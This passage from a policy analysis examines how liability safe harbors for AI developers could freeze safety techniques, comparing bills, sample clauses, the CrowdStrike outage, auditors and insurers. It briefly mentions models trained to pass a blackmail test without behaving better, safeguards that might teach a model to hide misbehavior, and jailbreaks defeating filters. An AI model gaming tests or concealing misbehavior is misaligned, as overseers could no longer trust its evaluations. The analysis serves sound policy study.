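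Under this plan, standards could never fall below a level already set. The rule protects the level of safety, not particular techniques, so the regulator could drop a method that research had discredited, as NIST dropped forced password changes, if the public remained at least as safe. The regulator could not remove a danger from the list that developers must address. That list includes harmful manipulation, so a developer could not drop persuasion from its own framework, as OpenAI did in 2025.

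ARI's plan would let the regulator require more than the industry customarily does. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the next edition could require it of everyone, which might make developers hesitate to demonstrate one. To deal with dangers that appear between editions, the government could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

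Under ARI's rules, a developer that stopped at the January test would have no liability defense to lose, but it would face penalties once the standards changed. ARI doesn't need to offer a defense because its rules are mandatory, whereas Ball's system is voluntary and has to give developers a reason to join. The risk of freezing safety techniques therefore comes partly from making a safety standard optional.

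### New models trigger more duties than new methods

The table compares these texts. "Not reported" means that the published accounts of the CLAIM Act draft do not address the point.

| Text and status | Yardstick | Strength of protection | Harms covered | Updating requirement | Grace period | Who revises the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act, in force since January 2026 | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | Defense to state penalties for violations the company finds itself | Banned uses of AI | Latest NIST version | None | NIST or another standards body |
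| Colorado AI act, as passed in 2024 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar | Defense to state enforcement for violations the company finds and cures | Discrimination | Latest version | None | NIST or another standards body |
| Private certification, 2025 proposal | A licensed certifier's standards | Immunity, or a rebuttable presumption as a fallback | Misuse by others | Annual audit | Up to the certifier | Competing certifiers |
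| California SB 813, March 2025 version, abandoned | A certifier's standards | Affirmative defense | Personal injury and property damage | Valid certificate on the date of injury | Up to the certifier | Private certifiers |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Audit under an identified standard | Evidence only | Any harm | None for developers | None | Standards bodies; the state reviews its criteria |
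| RISE Act, Senate bill | The developer's published documents | Immunity | Errors in professional use | Revised documents | 30 days | The developer |
| Illinois SB 3444, no vote by May 2026 | The developer's published protocol and report | Immunity without intent or recklessness | Disasters above a set size | None for similar models | None | The developer |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act, model bill | Reasonable practices and the state of the art | Evidence only | Harm from a defective model | Maintenance, and new tests when the model changes | None | Courts, case by case |
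| CLAIM Act, discussion draft | Not reported | Not reported | Harm by AI agents | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ARI blueprint, August 2026 | Federal minimum standards | None | Not a liability rule | Each new edition | Not specified | Federal regulator |

Several of these texts contain provisions that can require a developer to do something new when its model changes, but not merely because researchers have published a better test. The March 2025 version of SB 813 could require a new certificate after an update, SB 3444 requires a new report only for a materially different model, and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill lists new tests after a developer makes a model more capable or deploys it differently.

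The gap may be small for the newest models. Leading developers release models often, and Ball notes that they adjust existing ones almost weekly, so a rule triggered by changes to a model would apply many times a year. But the developer could run the same January test each time. The gap is larger for an older model that a developer still sells but no longer changes. Attackers keep learning new ways around its safeguards, while these provisions require the least of its developer.

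## Can a defense be written so that it rewards updating, and what does that cost?

A legislature can write a defense that rewards updating, but only by making the protection less certain or by having someone keep checking the firm. Both make the defense less attractive to the careless firms it is meant to draw in. Updating also causes some harm, because new safeguards sometimes fail.

### One clause written three ways

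The invented clauses below protect a developer that follows an imaginary Model Safety Standard. Suppose the January 2027 edition requires technique A, researchers publish technique B in June 2027, and the standards body adopts B in June 2029. As before, A costs the developer $10 million a year and leaves $40 million of expected harm, while B costs $18 million and leaves $15 million.

A dated clause might read:

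> A developer is not liable in tort for harm caused by its model if the developer used the safeguards in the January 2027 edition of the Model Safety Standard, or safer ones.

The developer stays with A for as long as the clause is in force, which costs society a net $17 million a year.

A current-version clause with a grace period would change the edition:

> A developer is not liable in tort for harm caused by its model if, when the harm occurred, the developer was using the safeguards in the current edition of the Model Safety Standard, or safer ones. For six months after a new edition appears, the developer may rely on the previous one.

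The developer can now rely on A until December 2029, thirty months after researchers published B. The delay costs society $42.5 million, and four-fifths of it comes from the slow standards body. Even then, the developer doesn't have to adopt B. It only loses its defense. Ohio's data-security safe harbor works the same way, since the Ohio Revised Code specifies that it gives nobody a new right to sue. The developer will switch only if ordinary liability is strong enough, which here means more than a 20 percent chance of having to pay for the remaining harm. A current-version clause can therefore fail either because the standard is old or because few victims sue.

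A legislature could reduce the delay by having each edition expire at a set time, such as eighteen months after publication, unless the standards body reaffirms it. Protected firms would then have a reason to support the next edition rather than resist it, although they might also press the body to reaffirm the old one.

The last version replaces the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption:

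> A court must presume that a developer took reasonable care if it met the current edition of the Model Safety Standard. The injured person can overturn the presumption by showing that a safer method had been public for at least 90 days and that a reasonable developer would have adopted it before the harm occurred.

The 90 days end in September 2027. If injured people then have a 40 percent chance of overturning the presumption and winning, A costs the developer $26 million a year, including damages, so the developer switches to B. The three-month delay costs society about $4 million. But if the chance is only 10 percent, because experts are expensive or judges exclude them, A costs $14 million a year and the developer keeps A at least until the standard changes.

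This clause follows both of Boyd and Ingberman's suggestions, since it refers to an outside standard without making compliance conclusive. Its main weakness is that courts can make the presumption harder to overturn, as the Texas Supreme Court did in the Honda seat-belt case. The sample clause leaves courts less room to do this by specifying what the injured person has to prove.

### Other ways to keep a protected firm moving

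A legislature can also limit what the defense protects against. A defense that blocks only punitive damages hardly changes the developer's reasons to adopt B, but it also gives a careless developer little reason to qualify. A defense that blocks ordinary negligence claims but not gross negligence claims gives developers much more protection. If victims could prove gross negligence only 5 percent of the time, A would cost the developer $12 million a year, and the developer would have no reason to switch to B. The gross negligence exception would probably apply only to a developer that had ignored repeated warnings.

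Protection can also expire, for example after six months, unless the developer passes a new examination. A developer that qualified with A in April 2027 would then have to qualify again in October, four months after researchers published B. Whether this prevents freezing depends on the examiner, who could ask for B or repeat the April examination.

A certificate could also lapse early if one of its assumptions failed, such as the assumption that no publicly known jailbreak gets past the model's filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this for audit findings. It would protect the public, but a developer could lose its defense without warning because of someone else's discovery, so it would need a short period to respond. A more basic limitation is that today's certificates would rest partly on what developers chose to tell their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance,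 and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

Another condition could require developers to follow new research and record why they have not adopted a newer method. A developer that had never heard of B would lose its defense. One that had rejected B would need to have recorded its reasons before anyone was hurt. It might note, for example, that B made its model refuse too many legitimate medical questions, and set a date to test B again.

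The danger is that lawyers will end up writing the explanations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that helped clients reduce their liability through box-checking or by burying damning information. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, adds that insurers may resist a safety improvement if adopting it would raise the standard of care courts expect. A duty to keep records therefore does little unless a court or auditor can reject a bad explanation, and that power makes the defense less certain.

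A defense can also reward results instead of naming a technique. If it required developers to keep expected harm below $20 million a year, A would not qualify, but B would, and so would any cheaper method invented later that met the limit. But nobody can measure expected harm that precisely, so a real defense would have to use test scores. Developers can train a model to pass a test without making it much safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures and protect them from gaming.

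Numerical limits also go out of date. Ball points out that many legal thresholds for frontier models predate "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from additional training late in development. Those thresholds would not have covered some models that were plainly at the frontier.

Finally, an agency or certifier could approve planned updates in advance, as the FDA does for some medical software, so that an improvement would not invalidate a certificate. Like the FDA's plans, the approval would permit updates without requiring them, unless it included a condition such as replacing a filter within 30 days after a jailbreak defeats it.

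### When the update does the harm

A rule that penalizes delay can make firms release safeguards before they understand them. For example, a developer that rushed to copy Anthropic's training on test-like cases in September 2025 could have ended up with a model that passed the blackmail test but behaved little better elsewhere.

An update can also do immediate damage on a large scale. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent Windows computers an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the installed software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The software tried to read memory beyond the data it had, and the computers crashed.

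CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had reached more than 8 million computers, according to Fortune (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks and retailers. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its software went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update belonged to a faster category for responding to new threats, which had no such stages. A bug in an automated check caused the check to approve the update. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, so the company trusted the process. Afterward, it introduced gradual releases for these updates and gave customers more control over them.

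Like that update, an AI developer's emergency filter is urgent, looks minor, and can go to every user at once. A gradual release would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's mistake within minutes, because the computers crashed. But a bad AI safeguard could make a model slightly worse at recognizing a medical emergency, or teach it to hide misbehavior, and a week of limited release might reveal neither. The outage therefore supports releasing updates in stages, and for AI those stages may have to be long.

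The lawsuits suggest that the law puts only modest pressure on a company that releases a bad update. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update and says it lost $550 million. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer.

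Even if Delta wins, its contract may limit damages to less than $10 million, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. That would be under 2 percent of its claimed loss. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that investors who accused CrowdStrike of misleading them lost in January 2026.

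Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, according to a securities filing by CrowdStrike. The company also reported in the filing that it had made settlement offers to some customers, that the total was too small to be material, and that insurance would cover it all. Delta's case was still in the evidence-gathering stage.

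A defense that encourages updating should therefore not excuse harm from careless updates. It could withhold protection when a developer released an update without testing it or rolling it out gradually. The need for testing is also the best reason for a grace period. In the example, each month without B costs society about $1.4 million. If an extra month of testing removes a 2 percent chance of a $200 million failure, it prevents $4 million of expected harm, which justifies the delay. If a second month would prevent only another $1 million, the developer should release B after the first.

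### Small firms and uncertain standards

Updating is hardest on small firms because much of its cost does not shrink with the size of the business. Suppose a developer with a tenth of the users still has to pay the full extra $8 million for B. Switching would prevent only $2.5 million of harm, so requiring the switch would waste money. The requirement could also drive the developer out of business and leave the market to larger rivals.

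Cyber insurance gives some idea of the burden. In a survey for the UK government's *Insuring Resilience* (2025), 65 percent of small and medium-sized firms reported having to meet specific security requirements, and half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 to meet them. Only 8 percent found the information from insurers and brokers very clear. The survey is a weak guide to small firms in general, since only 104 of the 9,000 that received it replied.

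Uncertainty can also defeat the purpose of offering a defense. A developer that expects to pay for 12 percent of the harm its model causes would pay $12 million a year without precautions. A reliable defense would persuade it to spend $10 million on A instead. But if a court might later decide that A was out of date, the developer also has to allow for $4.8 million in damages. Once it thinks the defense has more than about a 42 percent chance of failing, taking no precautions costs it less. A vague requirement to use the latest methods could therefore lead developers to adopt neither A nor B.

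This is a serious objection to the sample presumption clause, which depends on what a reasonable developer would do. One answer is to give small developers a fixed list of safeguards that a public body updates on announced dates, and to apply the open-ended test only to the largest companies. But a small developer can cause a large disaster, so the dividing line should depend on what a developer's models can do as well as on its revenue.

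### Who revises the standard

All of these clauses depend on whoever decides that B has replaced A. Developers know the most about new methods, but they also pay for every change. If they control the standards body, they can delay a revision or write it to match what they already do, as the makers of metal ladders seem to have done. This is capture, in which firms control a body that is supposed to regulate them.

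Ball's competing certifiers would be harder for the industry to capture than a single body, but they would be tempted to go easy on developers to keep them as customers. Ball would revoke a license only for serious misconduct.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules that would apply before things got that bad. Auditors would disclose their financial ties with developers, work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. The paper also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A common fund that assigned auditors to developers would fit that aim, because auditors could not attract more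 clients by being lenient.

Auditors might also be more careful if they were liable for bad audits, an open question in NTIA's report. The Future Society, a nonprofit that submitted comments to NTIA, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability. But it opposed making auditors fully responsible, because they can't be expected to detect every new kind of risk. It preferred dividing liability among developers, auditors and the businesses that use the models.

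Certifiers could also help spread new methods. Ball notes that developers risk violating antitrust law if they share safety information directly, but that a third party could pass it between them. A certifier that saw B working at one company could tell the others about it.

A government agency has less reason to please developers, but it may be slow and short of experts. One compromise is to let the agency decide only that a method no longer qualifies for the defense, after a short notice period, and let developers and auditors choose the replacement. The agency could then act on evidence that a method was failing without first having to agree on the merits of an alternative.

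### Pressure from insurers

Insurance might keep developers up to date without a new defense. An insurer pays when a developer it covers loses a lawsuit, so it has a reason to reduce injuries during the policy. It can charge careful developers less, inspect a developer's work, require particular safeguards, or refuse coverage. Most business policies last about a year, so the insurer can change its requirements at renewal without waiting for a legislature or a standards body.

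Insurers have sometimes improved safety in other industries. Trout notes that car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did and later lobbied for mandatory airbags. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they became 30 percent safer while monitored.

Early evidence from cyber insurance was discouraging. Schneier, in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quotes a conclusion that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". Insurers paid more attention to organizational procedures than to technical safeguards, rarely wrote basic security measures into their contracts, and offered only small discounts for better security. They also did little to check what customers told them. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) identifies just one case in which an insurer refused to pay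 because a customer had not followed the security practices in its contract.

Insurers became more demanding as attacks grew more expensive. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a normal safeguard. Drawing on interviews and workshops, Mott concludes in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* that cyber insurance can improve security, but only at organizations that can get it. According to SC Magazine's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023), a 2023 report from RUSI, a British security think tank, found growing evidence that insurance was raising minimum standards, especially among smaller firms.

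This evidence is suggestive at best. Insured firms may have been more careful to begin with, and the attacks that frightened insurers also frightened their customers. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* notes that insurers also struggled to agree on common minimum standards. An insurer may therefore lose customers to a competitor that requires less, as a strict certifier would.

Insurance also depends on the liability that a best-practice defense removes. If a developer is immune, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to ask for B. The same is true where the law creates little liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers relies on reporting and limited fines, unlike an earlier bill that would have made companies liable for harm. Trout argues that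 insurance works best when liability is clear and strict, because insurers then gain more from preventing harm than from legal maneuvering.

For now, many insurers are avoiding AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Several start-ups are trying to provide this coverage, according to an Institute for Law & AI post by an employee of one of them.

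Trout doubts that the market will solve the problem on its own, partly because overconfident founders buy too little insurance. Trout would prefer to require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own jointly, and to bar each of them from using an insurer of its own. The joint insurer would have to study the danger in advance because it could not wait for years of claims data. It would also benefit from its own safety research, because no competitor could copy the results and undercut it. But it would need outside supervision, since its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline.

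### How the options rank

The table ranks the drafting options by how well they would probably keep a protected firm updating its safety techniques, given the evidence. Nobody has tested any of them on AI developers, so the order of neighboring rows is a matter of judgment.

| Rank | Option | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protection from punitive damages only | Most American courts already do something similar; medical devices seemed to become safer under the pressure of lawsuits | Too small a reward to attract careless firms |
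| 2 | Rebuttable presumption | Economic theory favors tests that are not conclusive | Courts can make it too hard to overturn |
| 3 | Expiry and recertification | Reported breaches fell after New York required yearly certification, though that was a mandate | Lenient examiners |
| 4 | Credit for measured results | In AI experiments, methods developed against several tests also worked on a test held back | Developers can train for a known test |
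| 5 | Current-version clause with a grace period | No measured effect; an Ohio company could rely on one edition for over six years | Slow revision |
| 6 | Advance approval of updates | Removes a known delay for medical software, with no data yet on safety | Permits updates without requiring them |
| 7 | Duty to record why a newer method was rejected | No direct evidence, and firms often meet paperwork duties only on paper | Box-checking |
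| 8 | Protection from all but gross negligence | Device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability | Excuses ordinary delay |

Protection from punitive damages ranks first because it keeps most of the existing pressure on firms, which makes it the safest choice where they already take reasonable care. Where many firms take no precautions, a legislature may have to offer more protection, and the presumption is the better choice. The legislature could add an end date for each edition and an exception for updates that a developer released without testing. Each addition would give injured people another point to dispute in court, and the developer would have to pay lawyers to argue it.
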